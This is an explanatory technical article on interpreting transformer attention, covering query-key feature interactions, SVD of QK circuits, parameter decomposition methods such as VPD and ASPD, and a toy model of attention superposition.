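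The second step looks for the pairs that matter. With 2,400 features on each side and 12 heads in a layer of GPT-2 Small, there are about 69 million possible interactions. Their strengths alone are a poor guide, because two features may interact strongly but never occur in the same text. The model may even give such features similar directions to save space, since the overlap does no harm. The researchers therefore train a mask, which multiplies each interaction by a number $\mu$ and has a penalty that pushes these numbers towards zero. If $z^Q_m$ and $z^K_n$ are the activations on the two sides and $M^h_{mn}$ is the interaction strength in head $h$, the score becomes

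$$s^h_{ij} = \sum_m \sum_n z^Q_m(i)\; \mu^h_{mn} M^h_{mn}\; z^K_n(j)$$

The mask keeps an interaction only if removing it makes the attention pattern worse. In the three layers tested, it removed more than 99.9% of the interactions, leaving between 25,000 and 51,000 in each layer. But 80% to 95% of the features were dead, and removing their interactions doesn't make the pattern worse. Among interactions between live features, the mask removed 80% to 90%.

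The learned patterns were close to the originals, and the model lost little performance when it used them. This test is fairly easy to pass, because setting the patterns to zero doesn't do much damage either. Each dictionary had 14 to 20 active features per token. In the eleventh layer, only 270 query features and 466 key features were live, compared with tens of thousands in a typical residual-stream dictionary. The researchers think this may mean that attention uses surprisingly few properties of the text, but they also suspect their training was not good enough.

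Some of the pairs made sense, such as one that linked a month to earlier numbers that could be the day. Many others were opaque. The features were also active on more tokens than those of an ordinary SAE, so a typical feature gives less information about the text in which it occurs.

### Allowing only matching pairs

QK diagonalization, which Jermyn and colleagues described in April 2025, avoids the enormous table by pairing the features in advance. The first query feature interacts only with the first key feature, the second only with the second, and so on:

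$$s_{ij} = \sum_m z^Q_m(i)\; z^K_m(j)$$

A thousand features on each side then have a thousand interactions instead of a million. Training adjusts the features until the scores, after a softmax, match the head's original attention pattern. In some versions, all the heads in a layer share the same features, and a learned table sets how much each pair contributes to each head.

In the basic version, each feature detects a single direction, so each pair is a rank-one piece of the QK circuit. But an ordinary head's score is already a sum of $d_{\text{head}}$ products, one for each dimension of its queries and keys, so the new sum is simpler only if far fewer than $d_{\text{head}}$ pairs are active at a time. Jermyn and colleagues could not find a setup that achieved this with a normalised error of about 0.25 or less, which they considered a good match to the original patterns.

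Larger dictionaries didn't help. Around 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the effect on attention scores, regardless of dictionary size. When the method covered a single head, most of the other features were dead. When it covered a whole layer, about half of them raised scores and the other half lowered them, so their effects cancelled out.

A rank-one pair, which has one direction on each side, may be too simple a unit. In the "Aunt Mary Sue" example, the table of interactions had a rank of at least two, so it would need at least two pairs. If a head's rule involves 40 independent interactions among the features at a token, it needs at least 40 pairs. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that attention can't be broken into a reasonable number of rank-one pairs, although poor training could also explain their results. They then used pairs in which each side is a short vector instead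 of a single number. One pair can then represent several related interactions, but a person has to interpret a small space of directions instead of two.

### Taking the directions from the weights

Singular value decomposition (SVD) also splits a score into matching pairs, but it is exact and needs no training. It writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top, \qquad x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (u_k \cdot x_i)(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

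The query-side directions $u_k$ are unit vectors perpendicular to each other, and so are the key-side directions $v_k$. The singular value $\sigma_k$ is the strength of piece $k$. A QK circuit of rank 64 has 64 pieces. The account of head 1.5 in GPT-2 Small used a similar formula, but with the same directions on both sides and weights that could be negative.

A small example with three pieces shows why the strongest piece need not matter most:

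| Piece | Singular value | Receiving token | Attended token | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 24 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Piece 2 supplies 24 of the total score of 25, because both tokens extend a long way along its directions.

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, found that a few query-key pairs often account for most of an attention score in GPT-2 Small. They examined cases where a head put more than half of its attention on one token other than the first, using 256 sentences with two names. To include the head's biases, they added a 1 to the end of each token's vector and used a slightly larger matrix.

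To decide which pieces count, the researchers discard the largest set whose contributions add to zero or less. If the contributions are 10, 6, 3, 2, −1 and −4, the last four add to zero, so only 10 and 6 remain. By this measure, a head usually needed 20 or fewer of its 64 pieces, and often just two or three. The counts were also small for 256 passages of unrelated text.

The number of pieces varied with what the head does. Head 4.11, a previous-token head, mainly used one piece, while head 8.6 consistently used about six. Head 3.0, which attends to earlier copies of the current token, used a broad range of pieces, as expected of a head that has to compare whole tokens. When these heads weren't attending strongly to a token, they used completely different pieces.

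Franco and Crovella used the remaining directions to trace which earlier heads influence a score in the two-name sentences. A low count of remaining directions is only moderate evidence for the decomposition, because their rule discards as many directions as it can. Even 64 unrelated contributions would partly cancel, so the rule would keep fewer than 64 directions.

### Why singular directions might match features

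In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) asked whether these directions correspond to features and, if so, why. The correspondence isn't obvious, because singular directions come from the weights alone and must be perpendicular to each other, while features in superposition overlap.

The toy model starts from the small network in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which learns to store more features than it has dimensions. Without an attention head, it arranges 20 features in 10 dimensions as 10 pairs of opposite directions. The researchers then added a head and trained it to attend when the receiving token contained one particular feature and the attended token contained another. The head learned a single strong query-key pair whose two directions matched those two features. The two features also became perpendicular to all the others.

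In a larger version, with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head had to respond to 20 pairs. All 40 features in those pairs matched singular directions. In a smaller run with four pairs, the matches appeared one after another during training, starting with the pair that had the largest effect on attention.

A theorem gives the condition for an exact match when only one pair matters. If the columns of $X$ are the possible features of the receiving token and $x_1$ is the one that matters, training leads to a single piece with

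$$u_1 \propto (X X^\top)^{-1} x_1$$

and the same holds for the attended token. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, $X X^\top$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, so $u_1$ points exactly along $x_1$. Otherwise $u_1$ tilts away from the features that overlap with $x_1$. Suppose there are only two features, $x_1 = (1, 0)$ and $x_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. The formula gives $u_1 \propto (1, -0.75)$. This direction is perpendicular to $x_2$, so the head ignores $x_2$, but its cosine similarity with $x_1$ is only 0.8.

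Features in real models aren't evenly spread. Franco and colleagues measured this unevenness in GPT-2, using SAE features as a stand-in for the model's own features, and gave the features in their toy model a similar range of unevenness. The average similarity between features and singular directions stayed above 0.75 even near the top of that range. When a head had to handle more features than it had dimensions, some features shared a direction, but most singular directions still matched a feature.

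These results are easier to get in the toy model than in a language model. The toy model has only one head, so its features can be arranged to suit that head, whereas a language model's features have to serve many heads. If two heads need different sets of features to be perpendicular, the resulting arrangement may not be ideal for either. Franco and colleagues list the case of several heads as an open question.

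### The test over Pythia's training

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the researchers tested a consequence of their theory. If a head's singular directions match the features it looks for, and only a few of those features are present, then only a few query-key pairs should contribute to its attention score. The match develops during training, and as it does, the contributions should also become more concentrated.

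They measured contributions to relative attention, a quantity introduced by Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*. It is a token's score minus the average score of the other $m - 1$ tokens:

$$\tilde{s}_{ij} = s_{ij} - \frac{1}{m-1} \sum_{j' \ne j} s_{ij'}$$

If three tokens have scores of 5, 2 and 0, the first token's relative attention is its score minus the average of the other two, or 5 − 1 = 4. SVD splits this quantity into contributions just as it splits a score. To measure how even the contributions are, the researchers divided the square of their average size by the average of their squares. Four contributions of 2 give 4 / 4 = 1, the maximum. Contributions of 8, 0, 0 and 0 give 4 / 16 = 0.25, the minimum for four contributions.

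In Pythia-160M, this measure fell during training in the heads that earlier work linked to the two-name sentences. By the end of training, one to four pieces were typically enough to make up the attended token's relative attention. Some heads showed a much weaker effect, perhaps because they respond to more features at once.

The most likely alternative explanation is that a few very large singular values dominate every score. To test this, the researchers randomly rotated the singular directions but kept the singular values. The decline disappeared, so it depends on the particular directions. The largest contributions also often came from pieces with some of the smallest singular values.

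This is good evidence that training aligns singular directions with whatever these heads respond to. The study doesn't examine whether each direction stands for a property that a person would recognise. Franco and Crovella had earlier studied head 9.9 in GPT-2 Small, which is a name mover, and found that a token's strength along the head's key-side directions cleanly separated names from other words. But they hadn't studied in detail what the directions mean.

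### Singular directions or a learned dictionary

SVD has no error term and takes very little compute. But a 64-dimensional head has at most 64 directions on each side. A head that finds copies of the current token has to distinguish thousands of tokens, so each token is a mixture of many singular directions, and no direction represents any one token. The broad range of pieces in head 3.0 is consistent with this. Each head also has its own set of directions, which researchers have to interpret separately.

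A learned dictionary can hold far more features. Luger and colleagues used one with 10 million, and the same feature descriptions apply in every head. The features can overlap, as they would in superposition. However, part of the score ends up in error terms, and the explanation depends on a dictionary that was usually trained to reconstruct activations rather than to explain attention.

A head's rank stays limited however large the dictionary is. With 1,000 query features and 1,000 key features, the table of interaction strengths has a million entries, but its rank is still at most 64. The head therefore can't set each entry independently, and some features will interact only because they resemble others that need to. The table alone doesn't show which interactions the model relies on, so steering tests are important.

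The top pairs for a few texts also don't amount to a general rule. In the line-width head, for example, they gave no indication of the cutoff at 1986.

Some methods fall between single directions and millions of features. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) looks for small groups of dimensions within the space that queries and keys share. A score is high when features of the query and the key line up within one of these groups. Like the short vectors that Jermyn and colleagues turned to, these units can have more than one dimension if the behaviour requires it. Parameter decomposition instead learns its query-key pairs by splitting the weights during training.

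### Competition and position

All of these methods explain attention scores, but a head's output depends on the weights after the softmax, which also reflect other tokens' scores. Kamath and colleagues can compute a table of interactions for every position, including those that lower a score, but they have to look through the tables by hand to find which interactions determined the outcome.

Relative attention accounts for the other tokens only through their average score, which can hide a token with a similarly high score. Suppose three tokens have scores of 5, 5 and −15. The last two average −5, so the first token has a relative attention of 10, but it gets only half of the attention weight. With scores of 5, −5 and −5, its relative attention is still 10, but it gets nearly all of the weight.

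GPT-2 adds information about a token's position to the residual stream, where it can show up as a feature. Many newer models, including Pythia, instead use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their positions. This complicates splitting scores into feature pairs, because the score depends on the distance between the tokens as well as on their features. For example, a query of (1, 0) and a key of (1, 0) have a score of 1. If the distance between the tokens rotates one vector by 90 degrees relative to the other, the same features give a score of 0.

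With rotary encoding, the matrix between the two tokens therefore changes with their distance, so a table of feature interactions computed for neighbouring tokens may be wrong for tokens 50 positions apart. Kamath and colleagues describe their method for attention without this rotation and expect that it can be extended. They leave the role of position in real models to future work, but expect it to matter in texts that mention several people with titles, where a name should attend to the nearest title but the features alone would match all of them. Franco and colleagues added rotary encoding to their toy model and found that singular directions could still match features, even when the head had to take position into account.

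## Splitting the attention weights themselves

Singular value decomposition splits a head's QK circuit into pieces that must be perpendicular and can't outnumber the head's dimensions. Parameter decomposition also writes a weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, called subcomponents, but it learns them by testing which parts of the weights the model needs on each input. The subcomponents can overlap, and there can be more of them than the rank of the matrix. The same procedure works for the query, key, value, attention output and MLP matrices.

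### A two-by-two example

Training looks for a set of subcomponents of which any one input needs only a few. The model also has to give the same output whichever combination of the others a researcher removes. Take this matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}}_{A} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}}_{B}$$

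Subcomponent A reads the first number of the input and writes along (1, 0), while B reads the second number and writes along (1, 1). On the input (1, 0), B reads 0 and writes nothing, so removing all or half of B leaves the output unchanged. On (0, 1), the same is true of A. SVD would split this matrix into two pieces that each respond to both inputs.

Suppose (1, 1) is also a common input, for which A and B are both needed and together write (2, 1). A third subcomponent, C, could do this alone by reading the average of the two numbers and writing along (2, 1). A fourth, D = −C, would keep the sum equal to the original matrix. Each of the three inputs would then need only one subcomponent, and removing all the others at once would leave the output unchanged. But removing only D on (1, 1) leaves A, B and C, which write (4, 2), twice the correct output. The requirement to withstand every combination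 of removals therefore excludes C and D, which merely memorise one input.

In general, a subcomponent $c$ reads along a direction $v_c$ and writes along a direction $u_c$:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Splitting a matrix into more subcomponents than its rank is useful when features are in superposition. For example, a matrix that stores five features in two dimensions has rank two, but each feature can have its own subcomponent.

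### From gradients to random ablation

Braun and colleagues introduced the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in January 2025. Each component was a complete set of weights for the network, so a thousand components took as much memory as a thousand copies of the model. For every input, the method estimated each component's importance from gradients, kept the $k$ most important ones, and trained them to reproduce the model's output. Other loss terms made the components add up to the original weights and kept their rank low.

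In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) point out two problems besides the memory cost: researchers had to choose $k$ without knowing how many components the model needs for a given input, and gradients often poorly predict the effect of removing a component. Their stochastic method addresses all three problems. It uses rank-one subcomponents of single matrices, so a piece of a 768 × 768 matrix takes 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824. It also replaces the gradient estimate with a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1, which a small trained network predicts for each subcomponent on each input. An importance of 1 means that the model needs the subcomponent, and 0 means that removing any amount of it should make no difference.

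During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a mask with a random part $r_c$, drawn evenly from 0 to 1:

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c$$

The mask is always 1 when $g_c$ is 1, and can have any value from 0 to 1 when $g_c$ is 0. If $g_c$ is 0.4 and $r_c$ is 0.5, for example, the mask is 0.7. The loss penalises high importance values and differences between the masked network's output and the original's. The number of important subcomponents can therefore vary from input to input, and nobody has to choose $k$.

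In the toy model with five features in two dimensions, the stochastic method recovered one subcomponent per feature. Their directions matched the original weights almost exactly, and their lengths were within about 1%, while the attribution-based method's components were about 10% too short. A second version of the model added a 2 × 2 identity matrix, which passes every feature on unchanged. The attribution-based method failed on this version. The stochastic method still found five subcomponents for the features, but only two for the identity matrix, since two rank-one pieces are enough to build it and every input needs both.

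The two methods disagreed on another toy model, a network that used 50 neurons to compute 100 functions. The attribution-based method split the network's output matrix into 100 components, roughly one per function. The stochastic method found 50 subcomponents that tend to be active together, which suggests a single component of rank 50. Before running the stochastic method, the researchers had thought either answer was possible. They now think a badly chosen $k$ led the attribution-based method to the wrong answer. So the correct parts can be unclear even in a network built for testing.

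### Adversarial ablation

When thousands of unimportant subcomponents each cause a small error, random masks rarely select the combination that causes the largest error, and most of the errors cancel. A decomposition can therefore look robust on average and still fail badly for particular masks. Bushnaq and colleagues found such masks in decompositions trained only with random ablation. Their adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which the interpretability company Goodfire published in 2026, searches for the masks that change the model's output most and trains on those as well.

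VPD's loss has five terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} + \beta_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} + \beta_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}} + \beta_4 \mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}} + \beta_5 \mathcal{L}_{\text{leftover}}$$

The first two terms measure the KL divergence between the original output and the output with masked weights, for adversarial and random masks. The last term is the average squared size of what remains after subtracting all the subcomponents from the original matrices. This leftover always counts as unimportant, so the model has to work with or without it.

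The importance and frequency terms keep the description short. If a batch has $N$ token positions and $g_{t,c}$ is the importance of subcomponent $c$ at position $t$, then

$$F_c = \sum_t g_{t,c}^{\,p}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c F_c, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c F_c \log_2(1 + F_c)$$

With importances of 0 or 1, $F_c$ is the number of positions that need the subcomponent. The frequency term, which is new in VPD, favors splitting subcomponents that have two unrelated jobs. Suppose a subcomponent matters at 8 of 16 positions, 4 for each job. Splitting it into one subcomponent per job leaves the importance term at 0.5, so only the frequency term, which falls from about 1.6 to 1.2, favors the split. Signs of such double use in some decompositions helped motivate the term, where a subcomponent seemed to do one thing when it read a strongly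 positive number and another when it read a strongly negative one.

VPD also changes the network that predicts importance. The stochastic method used a separate small network for each subcomponent, which took only that subcomponent's activation as input. VPD uses one transformer that takes in the model's activations at every layer and position, including later tokens. Using later tokens is reasonable for attention, because whether the key at "it" matters depends on the queries at later positions.

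### Results on a four-layer model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a language model with 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile, a large text collection. The model has four layers, each with six attention heads of 128 dimensions. They decomposed all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices, but not the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back. Of the 38,912 subcomponents, about 10,000 were alive, and an average token used 205 of them.

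They tested how well the model predicts text when it keeps only some of the subcomponents. Besides the loss, they report how much of the original training would have produced an equally good model:

| Weights in use | Loss | Equivalent share of the original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the leftover | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
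| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The right-hand column looks worse than the losses because models improve slowly late in training, so a small difference in loss corresponds to a lot of compute. Still, the 205 subcomponents that supposedly suffice for a token produce a clearly weaker model than the original. For comparison, the researchers cite an SAE with 16 million features that replaced one layer of GPT-4 and reached 10%. VPD's result is in the same range, and VPD decomposes every layer, but the models differ too much for a close comparison.

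They also compared VPD with two kinds of transcoder, one that works on each MLP separately and one whose features can write to several layers. With all four MLPs replaced, VPD increased the loss less at any given level of sparsity. This held for three ways of measuring sparsity, which matters because a rank-one piece of a matrix and a transcoder feature are different kinds of unit. But VPD had trained on the model's final output, while the transcoders had trained to reproduce each layer's activations. With matched training objectives, VPD no longer had a consistent lead, though it held up better than the transcoders when tested on an objective not used in training. These comparisons cover only MLPs, so they don't show whether VPD describes attention better than Lorsa or an attention-output SAE.

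To measure interpretability, the researchers showed a language model several texts on which a subcomponent matters and one on which it doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. When only importances above 0.1 counted, VPD scored about as well as ordinary transcoders and better than transcoders trained on the final output. It scored much worse when lower values were included. The threshold seems fair, since dropping the low values hardly changes the loss.

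### Does a larger dictionary find more pieces?

An SAE or transcoder with a larger dictionary can often replace one broad feature with several narrow ones, a problem known as feature splitting. The number of features therefore depends partly on dictionary size. In the two-by-two example, C is a narrow piece of this kind, and training on masks should discourage it.

To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD with half, one, two and four times as many subcomponents as in the main run. Each run had between 6,500 and 7,000 live subcomponents, with nearly the same sparsity and reconstruction. (Here, a subcomponent counted as alive if it was active at least once per million tokens. The figure of 10,000 is based on a different criterion.) For the transcoders, by contrast, the number of live features grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

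The flat count is strong evidence that VPD doesn't produce extra pieces simply because it has capacity for them. But the count can also depend on the loss, so a flat count doesn't show that there is only one way to divide the weights. When the penalty on importance was too high, the stochastic method split the toy model's rank-50 component into roughly 100 pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues later traced most of that error to masks that could become negative, and they report that the count stayed flat in every model they have decomposed, even when they changed the settings extensively.

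Rank-one subcomponents also don't solve the problem that Luger and colleagues raised about Lorsa. A rule with many output directions, such as "copy the name you attend to", still needs many subcomponents. But their number can be limited to the number of dimensions involved, as with the two pieces of the identity matrix, instead of growing with the number of names.

The next step is to work out which subcomponents belong together. VPD's clustering method groups those that are important at the same token position. This suits MLPs better than attention, where a query and the key it matches usually belong to different positions. The researchers acknowledge that the method could miss the link between the query and key sides of an induction head.

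### How query and key subcomponents combine

The query weights of all six heads form one large matrix. A subcomponent of this matrix reads one direction $v_{Q,c}$ from the residual stream and writes a vector of 768 numbers, of which each head gets 128. If $u^h_{Q,c}$ is the part that goes to head $h$, then the head's query at position $i$ and its key at position $j$ are

$$q^h_i = \sum_c u^h_{Q,c}\,(v_{Q,c}\cdot x_i), \qquad k^h_j = \sum_{c'} u^h_{K,c'}\,(v_{K,c'}\cdot x_j)$$

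The attention score is the dot product of these two sums, so multiplying them out gives one term for every pair of a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent. The model's rotary position encoding adds a rotation $R_{i-j}$ for the distance between the tokens:

$$s^h_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \sum_c \sum_{c'} (v_{Q,c}\cdot x_i)\,\bigl(u^h_{Q,c}\cdot R_{i-j}\, u^h_{K,c'}\bigr)\,(v_{K,c'}\cdot x_j)$$

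The small leftovers of the two matrices contribute further terms. The outer factors measure how strongly the two tokens match the subcomponents and are the same for all heads. The middle factor depends only on the weights, the head and the distance.

Suppose two heads have two dimensions each, with the rotation and the square root left out. A query subcomponent writes (2, 0) in the first head and (1, 0) in the second. A key subcomponent writes (3, 0) in the first head and (0, 1) in the second. The middle factor is then 6 in the first head and 0 in the second. If the query subcomponent reads 0.5 from the receiving token and the key subcomponent reads 2 from the attended token, the pair adds 0.5 × 6 × 2 = 6 to the first head's score and nothing to the second's.

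Subcomponent pairs can be put in a table just as feature pairs can, but there are far fewer subcomponents than features because they only have to cover what the layer's own weights do. The model's second attention layer has 15 live query subcomponents and 48 live key subcomponents, which make 720 pairs per head, few enough for a person to look at. The bilinear dictionary method had to sort through about 69 million interactions for one layer of GPT-2 Small, though the comparison is rough because the models differ.

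Bushnaq and colleagues plotted the middle factor for each pair, head and distance. They adjusted its sign by what each subcomponent usually reads, since two negative readings raise the score just as two positive ones do. Some pairs work only at short distances. The strongest of these makes several heads attend to the tokens just before the current one. Other pairs are about equally strong at any distance, so they depend on which words are present and hardly at all on their positions.

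### A detector for "it is" and "there is"

One query subcomponent in this layer reads strongly from copula verbs, such as "is", "was", "seems" and "remains", which link a subject to a description. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed that the subcomponent's causal importance is usually low in "she is" or "they are" and high in "it is" or "there is", so the verb alone doesn't explain when the model depends on it.

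A query subcomponent can affect the output only if some earlier token has a key that matches it. This one interacts strongly with just two key subcomponents, one that responds to "it" and another that responds most to "there" but also to "here" and "it". In an example with invented numbers, the query subcomponent has an activation of 4 on "is", the first key subcomponent has an activation of 3 on "it", and the strength of their interaction is 0.5, so the pair adds 4 × 3 × 0.5 = 6 to the attention score. If the subject is "she" instead, the key subcomponent's activation is about 0 and the pair adds nothing. Removing the query subcomponent then has no effect, even though its activation is still 4.

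Both interactions are strongest in the fourth of the layer's six heads and weaker in the sixth. In the other four, the first pair has almost no effect. Together, the two interactions make the verb attend to the word that introduces the construction. This helps prediction because different text follows "there is" than follows "she is". The two pairs partly overlap, since both respond to "it is". But in a text containing "make it probable", only the pair with the "it" subcomponent picked out "it".

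The value subcomponents that tend to matter along with the keys are also largely the same for both, though one appears only with the "there" subcomponent. The researchers think these values carry grammatical information and content, but did not trace either into later layers.

The detector is a crude grammar rule. It doesn't distinguish the empty "it" of "it is unusual" from the pronoun in "it is mine". It also gives false positives over long distances, because the pair's strength stays high when the two words are far apart. A verb late in a text may attend to an unrelated "it" from an earlier sentence. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether a later layer or a larger model would do better.

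Such mistakes make the account more believable in one respect, since the decomposition evidently shows more than the rule a linguist would have written down. The evidence is still mostly observational. The researchers removed the main query subcomponent behind the attention to recent tokens, and that attention dropped in several heads. They report no comparable ablation for the copula detector and rely instead on the weights, the readings and the predicted importances.

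### Grounding the pieces in activation features

VPD learns from the model's final output, so the training signal for an early matrix has to pass back through every later layer. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) presents activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), which trains each matrix on its own output instead. ASPD also ties every subcomponent to a feature of the residual stream.

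ASPD learns a sparse dictionary for a residual-stream vector $r$ and a set of subcomponents for a matrix $W$ at the same time. Both have the same number of members, and feature $c$ switches subcomponent $c$ on or off. If $z_c$ is the feature's activation, $d_c$ its direction and $x$ the input to the matrix, the main loss is

$$\Bigl\lVert Wx - \sum_{c:\, z_c > 0} u_c\,(v_c \cdot x) \Bigr\rVert^2 + \Bigl\lVert r - \sum_c z_c\, d_c \Bigr\rVert^2$$

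For example, a "surname" feature at "Potter" might switch on a subcomponent of the value matrix, which reads something about the name and writes it into the value. The feature that controls a subcomponent can help researchers interpret it. The features for the query, key and value matrices come from the residual stream before the attention layer. Those for the output matrix come from the residual stream after the layer, because the matrix's input already mixes information from several tokens.

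Cao and colleagues compared ASPD with VPD and with a transcoder, which is nearly the same method except that one direction both switches a subcomponent on and determines what it reads. They used a single matrix from each of three models and the same kind of odd-one-out test, again with a 20% chance of guessing correctly:

| | GPT-2 Small (MLP) | Gemma-2-2B (MLP) | Qwen-3-8B (attention output) |
|---|---|---|---|
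| ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Transcoder | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |

VPD was close to chance on the two larger models, and counting only importances above 0.1 raised its scores to just 22% and 26%. This is the best available evidence on how VPD scales, but it comes from the developers of a rival method, who tested VPD on one matrix at a time with a smaller importance network than the original. On the only attention matrix in the comparison, the transcoder did as well as ASPD, so the advantage over VPD there seems to come from local training. But adding a local loss to VPD helped only a little.

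A second test deleted the subcomponents most closely tied to a chosen output feature and measured which features changed. In Qwen-3-8B, deleting ASPD's subcomponents concentrated the change on the chosen feature 6.7 times as much as deleting random subcomponents did, compared with 0.9 times for VPD. About 5% of the total change fell on that feature, which is a large share for one feature among tens of thousands, but the edit still mostly affected other features.

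So far, Cao and colleagues have completely decomposed only GPT-2 Small. Its 72 matrices yielded 442,368 subcomponents, including some from the circuit that handles sentences with two names. ASPD used an average of 32 subcomponents per matrix at each token, whereas VPD used about 9 in a smaller model.

ASPD's local training also drops VPD's requirements that the subcomponents add up to the original matrix and that the model withstand arbitrary combinations of removals. Adding either requirement to the transcoder made its subcomponents less interpretable in all three models. Without them, ASPD resembles a replacement layer for one matrix, because its subcomponents can reproduce the matrix's output on ordinary text without being parts of the matrix. Cao and colleagues agree that the removal requirement prevents feature splitting by design, and leave combining it with ASPD to future work.

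For queries and keys, a local loss also makes the subcomponents reproduce differences that the softmax makes irrelevant, which VPD can ignore.

### The cost of training

VPD's target model is tiny by current standards, but the importance network's published dimensions imply about 400 million weights in its eight transformer layers alone, six times as many as in the whole target model. Each training step also includes three steps of searching for harmful masks. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing a model only for a chosen kind of text. This might take much less compute, but it would miss subcomponents that the model uses only on other text.

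### What robustness to ablation establishes

A decomposition could use a separate set of weights for every text in the training data, each giving the right output on that text alone. It would reproduce the model's behaviour perfectly without explaining how the model works. It fails VPD's test because switching on several of these sets together would ruin the output. If a decomposition passes, researchers can combine its explanations. When one group of subcomponents accounts for text 1 and another for text 2, the two groups together must still give the right output on both.

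VPD only partly passes this test. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 40 after 320 steps. Guessing evenly among all 50,277 tokens would give at most about 11, so removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents makes the model far worse than guessing.

Complete robustness may be the wrong goal, though. In a network with superposition, computations that an input doesn't need can still add a little noise. Suppose there are 100 of them, half adding 0.1 to some number and half subtracting 0.1. Together they cancel out, but removing only the ones that subtract raises the number by 5. A thorough enough search will find that combination, even if the model makes no real use of any of the 100. To make it harder to tailor masks in this way, Bushnaq and colleagues apply the same masks to many texts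 at once when they evaluate a decomposition. They have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough, and suggest judging by the ablations that researchers would want to perform.

Even perfect robustness would show only that the chosen subcomponents suffice and that the others don't interfere. Other ways of dividing the weights might be equally robust, and some subcomponents might not be simple steps in the computation. VPD looks for a short list of weights, which is only an indirect way of finding a simple computation.

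Editing the original model directly gives a better idea of what particular subcomponents do. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed two MLP subcomponents that seemed to help close angle brackets, the probability of the closing bracket fell from 55% to 5%, and other closing symbols became more likely. They also rewrote a single subcomponent so that emoticons would end in "o", making a surprised face. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects, and the researchers say they picked an easy case. Both experiments changed MLP weights, where one subcomponent can have a large effect on the next word. An attention subcomponent's effect is harder to isolate because it also depends on a matching key or query and on which values the heads then move.

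## Whether one computation is spread over several heads

In the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, every query and key subcomponent they examined spans more than one head. The model may divide single computations among its heads, or the method may simply describe several heads with one subcomponent. Attention superposition is the stronger claim that a layer's heads share more computations than there are heads. Researchers disagree about whether anyone has found it in a language model.

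### Five computations in two heads

In January 2024, Anthropic described a toy model that has to fit five attention computations into two heads. Each computation $k$ has its own attention pattern $A^k$ and its own OV matrix $W^k$. The correct output at position $i$ adds up the results of all five, and a ReLU then turns negative numbers into zero:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \sum_j A^k_{ij}\, W^k x_j\Bigr)$$

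The token vectors $x_j$ hold random numbers. The attention patterns and OV matrices are sparse, so most of their entries are zero.

The model receives the five patterns and learns a table $M$, with one row per head and one column per computation. It uses the same table to mix the patterns and the OV matrices:

$$\tilde A^h = \sum_k M_{hk} A^k, \qquad \tilde W^h = \sum_k M_{hk} W^k$$

The two numbers in column $k$ form an arrow $m_k$ in a plane. After training, the five arrows had a striking arrangement, much like those in *Toy Models of Superposition*. To see how such an arrangement can work, suppose the arrows have length 1 and point 72 degrees apart. If just one computation attends from one token to another, with a weight of 1, the heads have these weights for that pair of tokens:

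| Computation that attends | Head 1 | Head 2 | 0.31 × head 1 + 0.95 × head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.59 | −0.81 |
| 5 | 0.31 | −0.95 | −0.81 |

Neither head by itself shows the pattern of computation 2. Head 1 has the same weight for computations 2 and 5, and head 2 also has a large positive weight for computation 3. The combination in the last column has a weight of 1 for computation 2 and at most 0.31 for every other computation.

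Multiplying out the two heads' outputs shows what the sharing costs:

$$\sum_h \sum_j \tilde A^h_{ij}\, \tilde W^h x_j = \sum_k \sum_l (m_k \cdot m_l) \sum_j A^k_{ij}\, W^l x_j$$

The terms with $k = l$ are the correct output. The others are interference, in which one computation determines where the head attends and another determines what it moves. Suppose computation 2 attends to a token and correctly writes 5 to one output number. At the same token, the OV matrix of computation 4 would write 2 to a second output number, and that of computation 1 would write 2 to a third. The interference is then −0.81 × 2 ≈ −1.6 in the second number and 0.31 × 2 ≈ 0.6 in the third. If both numbers should be zero, the ReLU removes the negative error and leaves the positive one.

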